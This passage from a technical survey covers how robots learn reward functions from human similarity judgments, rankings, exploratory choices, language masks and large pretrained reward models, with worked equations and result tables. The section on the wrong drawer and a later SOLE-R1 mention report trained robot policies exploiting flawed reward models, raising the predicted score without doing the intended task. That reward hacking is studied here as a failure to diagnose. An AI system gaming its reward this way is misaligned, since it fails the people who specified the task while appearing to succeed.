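| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.9 |

The two people disagree about the laptop, but both should answer that A and C are most alike, because those trajectories differ only by 0.1 in height. Liking or disliking a feature doesn't change how much two trajectories differ in it.

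Preference queries would give the robot different information. A and B have equal rewards for the first person, so a network trained on that person's preferences could give A and B the same embedding. A reward built on that embedding would predict that the second person picks A over B 50% of the time, whereas the Bradley-Terry model with that person's true reward gives 88%. Similarity answers from any person push the embeddings of A and B apart.

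The robot also learns from similarity answers what to leave out of its representation. If the elbow is raised in A and lowered in C, the person still pairs them, and training moves their embeddings together despite this difference.

### The triplet loss

Write φ(τ) for the embedding of a trajectory. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings:

d(τ, τ′) = ‖φ(τ) − φ(τ′)‖²

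If the person pairs P₁ with P₂ and leaves out N, the loss for that answer is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

Each term is a *triplet loss*. The first is zero when P₁ is closer to P₂ than to N by at least the margin α, and the second makes the same demand starting from P₂. Here are four cases with a margin of 1 and embeddings that consist of a single number:

| P₁ | P₂ | N | First term | Second term | Loss |
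|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 − 9 + 1 < 0, so 0 | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 − 9 + 1 < 0, so 0 | 1 − 4 + 1 < 0, so 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the odd one out sits between the two similar trajectories, so both terms are large. In the second row, P₁ is closer to P₂ than to N, but P₂ is closer to N than to P₁. The loss needs both terms because only the second penalizes that error. The third row shows why the loss needs a margin. Without one, a network could reach zero loss by giving every trajectory the same embedding. In the last row, both terms are zero, so that answer no longer changes the network.

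The person picks one of three pairs, so each answer carries at most 1.6 bits, compared with one bit for a preference query. *What Matters to You?* (2023) uses the same kind of triplets to define how well a robot's representation of camera images matches a person's.

### Adding a reward

To learn what a particular person wants, the robot keeps the embedding fixed and asks preference queries. A second network turns the embedding into a single reward, R(φ(τ)), and the robot fits this network to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. A new person or task needs a new reward network but no new similarity queries.

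This reward scores the whole trajectory, so it can capture the cup's closest approach to the laptop, which feature traces can't. But the networks in these experiments accept only trajectories of a fixed length. The reward is also no longer a weighted sum, because the second network has two hidden layers.

### Two simulated worlds

Bobu and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and on a simulated seven-joint arm:

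| | Grid world | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| States in a trajectory | 9 | 21 |
| Inputs | 19 (two coordinates per state and a final angle) | 2,037 (97 numbers per state) |
| True features | Distance to each of two obstacles and a laptop, size of the angle | Height above the table, tilt, distance to the laptop, distance to a person |
| Numbers in the embedding | 6 | 6 |
| Units in each of two hidden layers | 128 | 1,024 |

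When FERL's network was given this same large set of inputs, 97 numbers per state, it often relied on spurious correlations. The network for the arm has about 3.1 million parameters and learned from at most 1,000 similarity answers.

A program answered the queries. For a similarity query, it computed the four true features of each trajectory and paired the two trajectories whose features were closest. For a preference query, it picked the trajectory with the higher true reward, which was always a weighted sum of the four features.

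The researchers compared four other ways to get an embedding of the same size:

- **A variational autoencoder (VAE).** This network compresses a trajectory into six numbers from which a second network tries to rebuild it. It is *self-supervised*, meaning that it learns from the trajectories alone, without human answers.
- **Many preferences.** This multi-task method trains one embedding together with the rewards of 10 or 50 simulated people, using preference queries.
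- **One preference.** This does the same for a single simulated person who weighs all the features equally.
- **No training.** The network starts with random parameters.

Every method that used human answers received the same number of answers. With 1,000 queries in total, the multi-task method had 100 for each of 10 people or 20 for each of 50.

### Recovering the true features

In the first test, the researchers froze each embedding and used linear regression to predict the four true features from its six numbers. They fitted the regression on 80% of a set of trajectories and measured the squared error on the rest. With enough queries, the embeddings trained on similarity judgments had lower error than all the others in both worlds.

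In the grid world, the multi-task method did better with 10 people than with 50, and with 50 it did worse than an untrained network. With one person, the embedding may have fitted that person's preference too closely. A designer therefore has to balance the variety of preferences against the number of answers for each. Similarity queries avoid this tradeoff because the answers aren't specific to any one reward.

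The second test measured how well new rewards could be learned from the embeddings. The researchers picked 20 random sets of feature weights, fitted a reward to each using 10 to 190 preference queries, and counted how many held-out comparisons each fitted reward predicted correctly. They repeated this for different numbers of similarity queries, with and without first training the network as a VAE.

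| Similarity queries | Grid world | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Much the same accuracy as with 1,000 | Random performance without the VAE start, and no better than the VAE with it |
| 500 | Much the same accuracy as with 1,000 | Better than the other methods |
| 1,000 | Better than the other methods, and best with the VAE start | Better than the other methods, and best without the VAE start |

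The VAE did about as well as the other baselines in the grid world but much worse on the arm. It is trained to reconstruct every input, and most of the arm's 2,037 inputs describe where the joints are. The six numbers in its representation can't capture all of that, so they have to summarize the overall movement, which may leave little room for the tilt of a cup.

An untrained network often did better than one trained on other people's preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks had learned spurious features. In this test, all the baselines could keep adjusting their embeddings while learning the new reward, because they did better that way. SIRL did better with its embedding frozen. Because its embedding could change, the "untrained" baseline was ordinary deep reward learning from raw trajectories, with a narrow layer in the middle.

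The comparison doesn't count the similarity queries. For one person with one task, SIRL needed up to 1,190 answers, while direct learning had only 190. The researchers did not test whether direct learning would match SIRL if it were given 1,190 preference answers. Over 20 rewards, 1,000 similarity queries come to 50 per reward, so SIRL looks best for a robot that has to learn many rewards.

These tests show transfer to new preferences but give little evidence about transfer to new scenes. The grid world's 19 inputs don't include the laptop's position, so the embedding would still measure distance to the old square if someone moved the laptop. The arm's inputs do include the positions of objects, but the researchers describe varying only the start, the goal and the shape of the path. The grid world is also small. If the robot moves one square at a time without diagonals, there are only 70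 nine-state paths between opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid. With seven possible angles, that makes 490 trajectories for each starting corner, so 1,000 queries probably included most of them. No robot optimized the learned rewards, which is the step where Tien and colleagues' rewards had failed.

### Ten people and a much smaller gain

For the user study, the researchers removed the person from the arm's scene and kept two features, height above the table and distance to the laptop. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, and explained both features to them. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries about animated trajectories that they could replay and view from any angle.

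The researchers then gave each participant a situation that implied a preference. For example, smoke in the kitchen meant the robot should stay high above the table. Each participant answered 100 preference queries with that situation in mind. The researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it only with the untrained network.

The error in predicting the two true features was half that of the untrained network (p < .0001). The gain in reward accuracy was also significant but much smaller than in simulation. The researchers checked it in three ways:

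| Similarity answers from | Preference answers from | p-value | Variation in accuracy explained by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten people | Each person | .025 | 25% |
| The other nine people | Each person | .043 | 21% |
| All ten people | A program | < .001 | 47% |

(The last column follows from the published F statistics, each with 18 degrees of freedom.)

The second row shows the results of transfer to a new person, who gave preference answers but no similarity answers. Accuracy was almost the same as in the first row, which is encouraging for a company that wants to collect similarity answers from some customers and use them for others. But everyone in the study had just heard the same two features described, so they had little room to differ about what mattered. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" what participants paid attention to.

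Accuracy rose slightly for both methods when a program answered the preference queries, so noise in people's preference answers explains part of the smaller gain. The display explains some of it too, since some participants found that the same trajectories looked more or less alike depending on the viewing angle. Participants also took longer over some queries than others, and the researchers suggest that slow answers could count for less in training.

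### When two features pull apart

Some participants reported struggling to weigh the two features against each other. This is a problem for the basic idea, because how someone weighs features is part of their preference.

Suppose trajectory A passes low over the laptop, B passes high over it, and C stays low and far away. A and B are equally close to the laptop, and A and C are equally high. Someone who thinks mostly about the laptop will pair A with B, and someone who thinks mostly about height will pair A with C. Similarity answers can show how much a person thinks the laptop matters, but not whether they want the cup near it or far from it.

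If two people give these opposite answers, no embedding can satisfy both. In the terms measured from A, the first person's answer contributes d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α to the loss, and the second person's contributes d(A, C) − d(A, B) + α. The distances cancel when these are added, so the sum is at least 2α however the network arranges the trajectories. When the two distances differ by no more than α, the loss is the same whichever pair is closer, so such disagreements don't determine the relative size of the two features.

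If nearly everyone thinks mostly about the laptop when judging similarity, height will take up little space in the embedding. A later reward can still magnify a small difference in height, but learning that reward takes more preference answers. If height never changes an answer, the embedding may not capture it.

The simulated people did not have this problem because they all gave the four features fixed and equal importance. The real embedding may have mixed the features together, since accuracy in the study was slightly higher for the six participants whose assigned preference involved both height and the laptop. An embedding that mostly recorded the sum of the two would work better for them than for someone who cared about height alone, but a group of six is too small for this to be more than weak evidence.

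The researchers propose building the embedding in stages and using the current estimate to choose later queries, so that fewer features change at once.

### What is lost without names

The triplet loss depends only on distances, so any change that preserves distances leaves it the same. Suppose the embedding holds closeness, c, and height, h. Training could equally well produce these two numbers:

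u = (c + h) / √2 and v = (c − h) / √2

Trajectory A, with closeness 1 and height 0, becomes (0.71, 0.71). Trajectory B from the earlier example, with closeness 0 and height 1, becomes (0.71, −0.71). The squared distance between them is 2 both before and after the change. The change rotates the features by 45 degrees and reflects them, so neither new number measures closeness to the laptop or height alone.

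More queries don't remove this ambiguity. In *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, Arias-Castro (2015) proved that if points fill a connected region and we know which of any two points is closer to a third, their arrangement is fixed except for rotation, reflection, scale and position. Such comparisons can therefore make the representation accurate, but they leave its axes arbitrary. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) notes that comparisons also can't rule out a rotation or reflection of points on a sphere. SIRL gets less information than the 2015 theorem assumes, because each answer identifies only the shortest of three distances.

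A linear reward works just as well on the rotated features, but a person reading its weights would be misled. For the first person in the earlier example, who disliked both closeness and height, the weights change from (−1, −1) to (−1.41, 0). For the second person, they change from (+1, −1) to (0, 1.41). Each person now appears to care about only one thing, and the two appear to have nothing in common. SIRL has no weights to read in this way because it computes the reward with a network.

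The lack of names also rules out contextual feature queries and requests like those of Merker and colleagues' robot, which named the feature it was uncertain about. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), a survey, rates named features as highly interpretable and says that embeddings trained with human supervision may be interpretable to the system's designer but are hard for end users to interpret.

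The survey suggests translating the embedding back into features that people understand and showing examples labelled with those features. The simulations used linear regression for this translation, but it needed the true feature values of many trajectories, and anyone who can supply those values already has names for the features.

Another option is to show which trajectories the robot treats as similar. In a simplified grid world with only a laptop and the cup's angle, Bobu and colleagues picked a trajectory that stayed far from the laptop with the cup on its side. The closest trajectories in the embedding took different routes but shared both properties. A person could notice if such a group looked wrong, but the group would look equally good if the embedding had encoded something else those trajectories share, such as ending in the same part of the grid.

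### Learning from what people try out

Answering similarity queries is extra work for people before the robot learns what they want. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, removed this step by using choices people make anyway while setting up a robot.

In one study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. The signals showed that the robot was waiting, was searching, had found an item, or had found something it couldn't carry. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. Participants could scroll through about 100 options at a time and try any of them on the robot.

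The method, CLEA, divides each set of options into those the person tried and those they ignored. It draws two options from one group and one from the other, then applies the same two-way triplet loss as SIRL. If someone tries 5 of 100 options, this gives 10 × 95 + 4,465 × 5 = 23,275 possible triplets. Participants tried 73 options on average, spending about nine seconds on each. They took 27 seconds to answer an ordinary query by choosing the best of three options.

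These triplets are weaker evidence than similarity answers. Someone may ignore a siren because it is loud and a lullaby because it is slow, but the loss still pulls the two sounds together. People also choose what to try partly based on what they like, so the data reflect preferences as well as features. The method relies on different people trying different things, and the researchers found that options that seemed unrelated to one person's taste were still informative about other people's.

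To test the features, the researchers recruited 42 new people, each of whom ranked sets of five options for one signal and one type of behavior. They fitted a reward to 70% of each person's data and tested it on the rest. The version that combined CLEA with an autoencoder did best overall. The researchers also trained a network of the same design directly on each person's rankings, without learning features first.

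| Type of behavior | Accuracy with CLEA and an autoencoder | Accuracy with direct learning |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| Sounds | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| Head movements | 97.1% | 56.9% |

The third row is probably the weakest evidence for CLEA, though it looks like the strongest. An untrained network with frozen parameters was also among the best methods for head movements, and no two methods for learning features differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The benefit apparently came from having fixed features, which left less to fit from one person's rankings, and the choices of the first 25 people added little. For videos and sounds, CLEA with an autoencoder was significantly better than the untrained network, the autoencoder alone and a large pretrained model.

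Two of each person's ten rankings reused the winners of earlier rankings, so some options probably appeared in both the training and the test data. This overlap may also partly explain the high accuracies.

With a linear reward and only eight features, the best method for each type of behavior was a version of CLEA, but the best version differed by type, so a designer would have to find it by testing. CLEA alone was best for head movements and did very poorly for videos. The researchers think an autoencoder can hurt with head movements because gestures of fear and excitement have similar joint angles, so reconstructing the angles gives similar representations to gestures that people see as very different.

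Dennler and colleagues didn't tell participants what to care about, which avoided the main weakness of the SIRL study but left them with no true features to check against. They measured "explainability" by how close each new person's favorite signal was to the nearest one designed by the first 25 people. A nearby example would help explain a choice, but no participant saw such an explanation or judged whether it made sense. The approach also depends on curiosity, and someone who already knows the robot may have no reason to explore.

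### One encoder, several groups of users

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, learned the shared representation without any human answers. Their method, PREC, pools the trajectories shown to all users and trains an *encoder*, a network that turns each state and action into features, so that the features can be used to predict how the state will change in the next step. Because this stage doesn't use people's answers, their mistakes can't affect it.

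PREC then freezes the encoder and learns rewards from users' labels of short clips as good or bad. It learns a small, preset number of rewards, rather than one for everyone or one per user, and assigns each user to the reward that best explains their labels. Each reward has its own *decoder*, a network that turns the shared features into a score.

Suppose a user labels three clips good, good and bad. The first decoder gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 that the clips are good, so the probability of the user's labels is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34. The second decoder gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the algorithm assigns the user to the first group. It then retrains the decoders on their new groups and repeats the assignment.

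A group with very few users could end up with a decoder that fits only those users' mistakes. To prevent this, every user's labels also count a little towards the other groups' decoders, which the researchers call a leak.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated running and walking robots with 30 simulated users, who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. Each user's true score was a weighted average of three hand-written features, such as stable posture and steady direction. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward and scored the policy with the true preferences of the users in that group, which is a harder test than predicting held-out answers. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, for the full method and for versions with one part removed.

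| Robot | Full method | Ordinary network in place of the pretrained encoder | No leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.417 | 0.436 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.643 | 0.747 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.512 | 0.551 |

The encoder contributed more than the leak on every robot, though neither made much difference on HalfCheetah. With three or five groups and no noise in the labels, PREC also did better than both a single reward for everyone and a separate reward for each user. Fifty labels were apparently too few to learn one person's reward alone.

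Having few rewards also makes it possible to inspect them by testing. Nobody can read the decoders, but a manufacturer can test three policies thoroughly before release, which it could not do for thousands of individual ones. Kim and colleagues have in mind products such as powered exoskeletons, which need regulatory approval in the United States.

The tests involved no real people or physical robots. They also suited the encoder, because posture, speed and direction are closely tied to how a robot moves, and features that predict movement are likely to capture them. But a laptop that a robot arm never touches has no effect on the arm's movement, so an encoder trained this way could predict every next step correctly without recording where the laptop is. No number of labels could then teach a decoder to avoid the laptop.

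## Rewards learned from camera images and large robot datasets

A camera image shows a laptop whether or not the robot touches it, and nobody has to choose which coordinates to include in the state. But even a small color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so there are far more spurious features that a model could learn.

Some researchers use a person's answers to tune a vision network to that person's preferences. Others train a large model on videos of many robots and tasks, then use it to score how well a robot does new tasks, without asking anyone. If such a model works for every task and every owner, people may not need to teach robots features.

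### Tuning a vision network with rankings

*Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning* (RAPL), the method in *What Matters to You?*, starts with a person ranking three videos of a robot. Training tunes an encoder so that the best video, A, is closer to the second-best, B, than to the worst, C. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with distances in place of rewards:

P = exp(−d(A, B)) / (exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C)))

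In one task, the robot has to push two objects to a goal, and the person wants it to push them together. Suppose A and C look almost the same, but in C the robot pushes the objects one at a time. The encoder has to respond to the gap between the objects and ignore most of the rest of the image to place A closer to B than to C. Unlike SIRL's similarity answers, these rankings depend on what the person likes, so another person may have to give new ones.

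The encoder turns each frame into 32 numbers, and *optimal transport* measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames as cheaply as possible. In a video of T frames, each frame has a weight of 1/T to distribute among the frames of the other video. If μ(t, t′) is the weight that goes from frame t to frame t′, and c(t, t′) is the difference between their embeddings, then

d = the smallest possible value of Σ c(t, t′) μ(t, t′)

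Suppose each video has two frames and the encoder turns each frame into one number. The frames of a video the person likes become 0 and 4, and the robot's become 1 and 4. Matching them in order gives an average difference of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, while the opposite matching gives ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5. The distance is the smaller value, 0.5.

The same calculation provides the reward. The robot compares its video with the closest of ten expert videos, and each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the cost, here −0.5 and 0. This method needs no separate reward network, so all the person's answers are used to train the encoder. The cost ignores the order of the frames, so a robot that pushed the objects away from the goal could match an expert video of objects being pushed toward it. This matters less when the objects always start away from the goal.

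In simulation, a program ranked 150 sets of three videos. A Franka arm trained on the resulting reward succeeded about 70% of the time, about as often as one trained on the true reward. Five other encoders, used with the same transport calculation and expert videos, led to success rates of about 10% or less, which is good evidence that the higher success came from the rankings. Success fell to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

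A network that learned the reward directly from the same 150 rankings also failed. Maps of the most influential image areas highlighted the arm and the background for this network, but the objects and the goal for RAPL. With 300 rankings, the direct method improved but remained far behind RAPL. RAPL had an advantage in this comparison because the direct method could not use the ten expert videos.

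A reward that RAPL learned only from rankings and expert videos of the Franka arm also trained a Kuka arm about as well as the true reward did. The task and the preference stayed the same, so this shows transfer to a new robot but not to a new task or person.

### Twenty rankings on a real arm

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) moved from simulated rankings to real ones. Their robot could already do three tasks but often did them in ways the user disliked, such as gripping a cup by the inside or squeezing the middle of a bag of chips. They trained RAPL on 20 of the user's rankings per task, used its reward to produce 200 more, and adjusted the robot's policy to favor the higher-ranked motions. The user then judged the robot's behavior in 15 test scenes.

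| Share of scenes with good behavior | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 amounts to only one or two scenes. RAPL clearly did better than the direct method with 20 rankings, but for the cup and fork its lead over the direct method with 60 is too small to be meaningful. Needing fewer rankings is a practical advantage because collecting 200 for one task took about a day.

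### Reward models for any instruction

Twenty rankings per task is still a lot for a household robot with hundreds of tasks. A *general-purpose reward model* takes a video and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and returns a score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to evaluate robots.

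The easiest training label to obtain is the fraction of a successful demonstration that has elapsed, which is 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. *Large Reward Models* (2026) labels videos from 24 sources this way. But successful demonstrations contain few setbacks, so ReWiND, a method from 2025, also plays parts of them backwards and trains a small network to lower its score as the robot appears to undo its work. Real setbacks can look different. For example, a dropped cup doesn't move like a cup in a reversed video of a robot lifting it.

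In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure by changing the instruction paired with a video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Their model scores a video of a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

They tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on 45,072 examples and tested them on 2,831 others with new task descriptions. The 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.89 before tuning and 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Without the artificial failures, the 4-billion-parameter version's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

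The larger version also worked as a reward on a real arm, in two tasks that were not in its training data. Reinforcement learning raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With a person judging every attempt, success reached 75% at moving the monkey and 90% at opening the drawer.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on over a million videos from 21 types of robot, including many failures. The model predicts progress, whether the task is complete, and which of two videos is better. A program, rather than people, labeled the training comparisons by assuming that a success is better than a failure, a video of the instructed task is better than one of another task, and a forward video is better than a rewound one.

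The researchers tested the model on 976 videos from new scenes. These showed six types of body, including human hands, and three of the six were not in the training data. They also tested versions with parts removed:

| Version | Correlation with time | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
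| The same, with a larger ReWiND network in place of Qwen3-VL | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The ranking score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The correlation with time is nearly the same for the first three versions because it uses only successful videos, on which simply measuring elapsed time would score perfectly. The last row is strong evidence that large-scale pretraining helps, since the smaller network had the same robot data and could barely rank new attempts.

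### Progress and preference

*TacStyle* (2026) distinguishes a task (what the robot should do) from a style (how a user wants it done). General-purpose reward models mostly score the task.

Suppose the robot can carry the cup over the laptop or around it, and either way the cup ends upright on the table. RoboReward's scoring guide is based on the final state, so both attempts get a 5. Robometer's progress labels rise from 0 to 1 along both routes. More demonstrations with these labels would not teach a model to prefer the route around the laptop.

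The RAPL experiments test this problem directly. One baseline, trained to measure progress from 500 demonstrations, learned the task but not the preference for pushing objects together. It gave high rewards to a robot that pushed objects towards the goal one at a time. When the researchers dropped the preference in a simpler simulated world, the baseline was about as successful as RAPL.

A person could put the preference into the instruction, such as "carry the cup to the table without passing over the laptop". This works only if they know what they want and the model can check for it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can change the reward for the same trajectory. In tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues, models had the most trouble tracking progress when the robot broke a condition of the task, such as where an object should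 go.

### The wrong drawer

A reward model can give credit for behavior that only looks similar to what the person wants, even when the instruction states it exactly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, with Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's own judgment of success instead, success rose by 13.9 points and these failures by 1.6.

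Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The usual checks would not have revealed this, because most failures accomplished little and scored low, which raised the overall figure.

A short calculation shows why both outcomes became more common. If training raises the reward while keeping the policy close to the original, the ideal policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by exp(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the attempt's reward, and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original policy. The table gives every attempt with the same outcome the same reward and sets β to 2, which roughly matches the size of the change in the experiment.

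| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Predicted share | Actual share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Training makes an outcome more common if it scores above average, even if success scores higher. The same reasoning applies to personal preferences. If the routes over and around the laptop get the same score, training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so the robot carries more cups over the laptop as it gets better at the task. Robometer's training recipe also penalizes every time step, which would tend to favor the shorter route.

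The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% with Robometer, but only to 10% when the simulator supplied the reward. RoboReward produced the same pattern in simulation.

In further tests, Robometer gave higher scores to videos of the middle drawer even when the instruction named the upper one. In a task with two similar red cubes, it gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube was in one particular position. Training with the wrong cube in that position raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, while training with the right cube there eliminated them. *ARS* (2026) found that several other reward systems also gave credit for handling the wrong object, even with only two to choose from.

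Luo and colleagues removed the effect by putting every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place in the simulator, then scoring new images of the scene. This method needs no human labels, but it would hide damage. If the robot knocked over a laptop that the instruction didn't mention, the new images would show the laptop upright in its original place.

### How much scale helps

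Liang, Lin and colleagues compared 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. When scoring finished attempts, several models ranked the most complete attempt highest in at least three quarters of the tasks, compared with less than half for a random choice.

The models were much worse at noticing setbacks. When shown pairs of images, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, detected 36% of the moments when the robot lost progress, and about two thirds of its reports of lost progress were wrong. Judging from the published figures, a program that always answered "progress is rising" would be right about 90% of the time, more often than any of the models.

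Larger models did not consistently do better. VLAC, another reward model, scored 0.171 with 2 billion parameters and 0.169 with 8 billion on a measure that combines how many setbacks a model detected with how many of its reports were right. RoboReward's larger version was more accurate on its own benchmark but slightly worse at ranking Robometer's new scenes (0.47 against 0.50). Strong general-purpose models can also fail when robots are trained to maximize the rewards they give. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that with models such as GPT-5 as the reward, robots mostly failed by learning to raise predicted progress without finishing the task.

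Both the amount and the kind of training data mattered. Robometer's ranking score was 0.55 when it trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when it trained on its own collection, which has over twenty times as many videos. Adding comparisons to progress labels made a larger difference, raising the score from 0.31 to 0.54. The program that generated those comparisons paired successes with videos of other tasks. Pairs in which a robot does the same thing to two different drawers would address the error more directly, as Luo and colleagues suggest.

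Large-scale training can also make targeted data more useful. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tuned Robometer on about 11,000 examples of robot failures and corrections, and its ranking score on that kind of data rose from 0.44 to 0.80. Qwen3-VL, without the earlier robot training, reached only 0.10 after the same tuning. RAPL also depends on pretraining, since it adjusts only the last layer of a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. The two approaches could therefore be combined by training a general model to judge the task, then using a person's rankings to adjust it to their preferences. The Robometer experiment doesn't show that 20 rankings would be enough, because it used thousands of examples, none of which concerned a personal preference.

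### What a person can check

Neither approach produces a list of named features with weights. With RAPL, a person can watch the expert videos that the robot is trying to match, see which frames the transport calculation pairs up, and look at a map of the image areas that influence the encoder. But a map that highlights two objects doesn't show whether the encoder measures the distance between them or something else about them.

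With a general-purpose model, a person can plot the score over the course of a video and see whether it falls when the robot drops something. They can also change the instruction and check whether the score changes, which would have exposed the problem with the drawers. But a smooth curve doesn't prove that the score was based on the relevant parts of the images. When the camera showed nothing of the task, most models that compared pairs of images still indicated progress, and none of the 27 had an output for cases where progress couldn't be judged.

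Luo and colleagues offer a more systematic check before training. A person labels between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained robot, then compares the average score of the unwanted attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. If the unwanted attempts score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven it was done before training. An owner could do the same with attempts that pass over the laptop, but only after realizing that the laptop matters.

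## Using language to tell a reward model which inputs to ignore

Giving a reward model an instruction does not ensure that its score depends on the right object. In the drawer experiments, the model received an instruction that named the middle drawer but still rewarded opening the upper one. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) therefore uses the instruction a second time during training, to identify which inputs should not affect the reward.

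Demonstrations and instructions are ambiguous in different ways. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may want to avoid the laptop, stay near a person on the other side of it, or move in a curve. The words "stay away" rule out the last two explanations but don't identify what to avoid. If the path moved away from only the laptop, the path and the words together indicate that the laptop is the thing to avoid.

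### Deleting objects before learning

An earlier method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), removes irrelevant objects from the robot's view altogether (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024, *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*). It first turns an image into a list of named objects and their locations. A language model then picks the objects that matter for the instruction, and LGA draws a new image whose pixels are 1 where those objects are and 0 elsewhere.

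LGA learns no reward. It trains a policy π to copy the demonstrated actions by minimizing the average of

‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²

where ℓ is the instruction, a is the person's action and f(s, ℓ) is the new image. The policy never sees the instruction itself. A policy trained to fetch tomatoes and apples can therefore respond to "bring me a fruit", because the language model has already marked the fruit in the image.

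The researchers tested LGA on 13 simulated tasks with an arm that moved, rotated or swept objects. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, its policies succeeded more often than those trained by ordinary imitation learning. The policies did about as well when GPT-4 alone chose the objects as when a person corrected its choices. In a study with 18 people, correcting GPT-4's list of objects took much less time than typing one from scratch (p < .001).

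These tests made the first step easy, because the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects. On a real four-legged robot, most failures came from a captioning model that found an object but described it badly. The first three authors also decided which objects mattered in each task, so the results partly measure how well GPT-4's choices matched their common-sense judgments.

If the language model wrongly drops an object, no number of demonstrations can teach the policy about it. Peng and colleagues also tried a cautious version that gave the policy both the original image and the new one. Both versions handled new colors and distracting objects better than imitation learning did.

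### Penalizing a change in the reward

*Masked IRL* keeps all the inputs and trains the reward to ignore some of them. The state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of a person and a laptop, and one for the height of the table. For each demonstration, GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of these numbers, then labels each number 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. These 19 labels form the *mask*, m. For "stay away from the laptop", a mask based on horizontal distance has four 1s, for the two horizontal coordinates of the hand and the two of the laptop.

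Training then changes one irrelevant number at a time and checks whether the reward changes. The *masking loss* is

L_mask = average of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

The average runs over the demonstrations, and the sums run over the states in each one and the 19 inputs. In s⁽ʲ⁾, input j has a random number between 0 and 1 added to it, and the other inputs stay the same. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the relevant inputs from the sum, so the reward can respond to them freely. The total loss is

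L = L_IRL + λ L_mask

where L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss for fitting the demonstrations. The researchers set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot. Without L_IRL, a reward that was zero everywhere would be a perfect solution.

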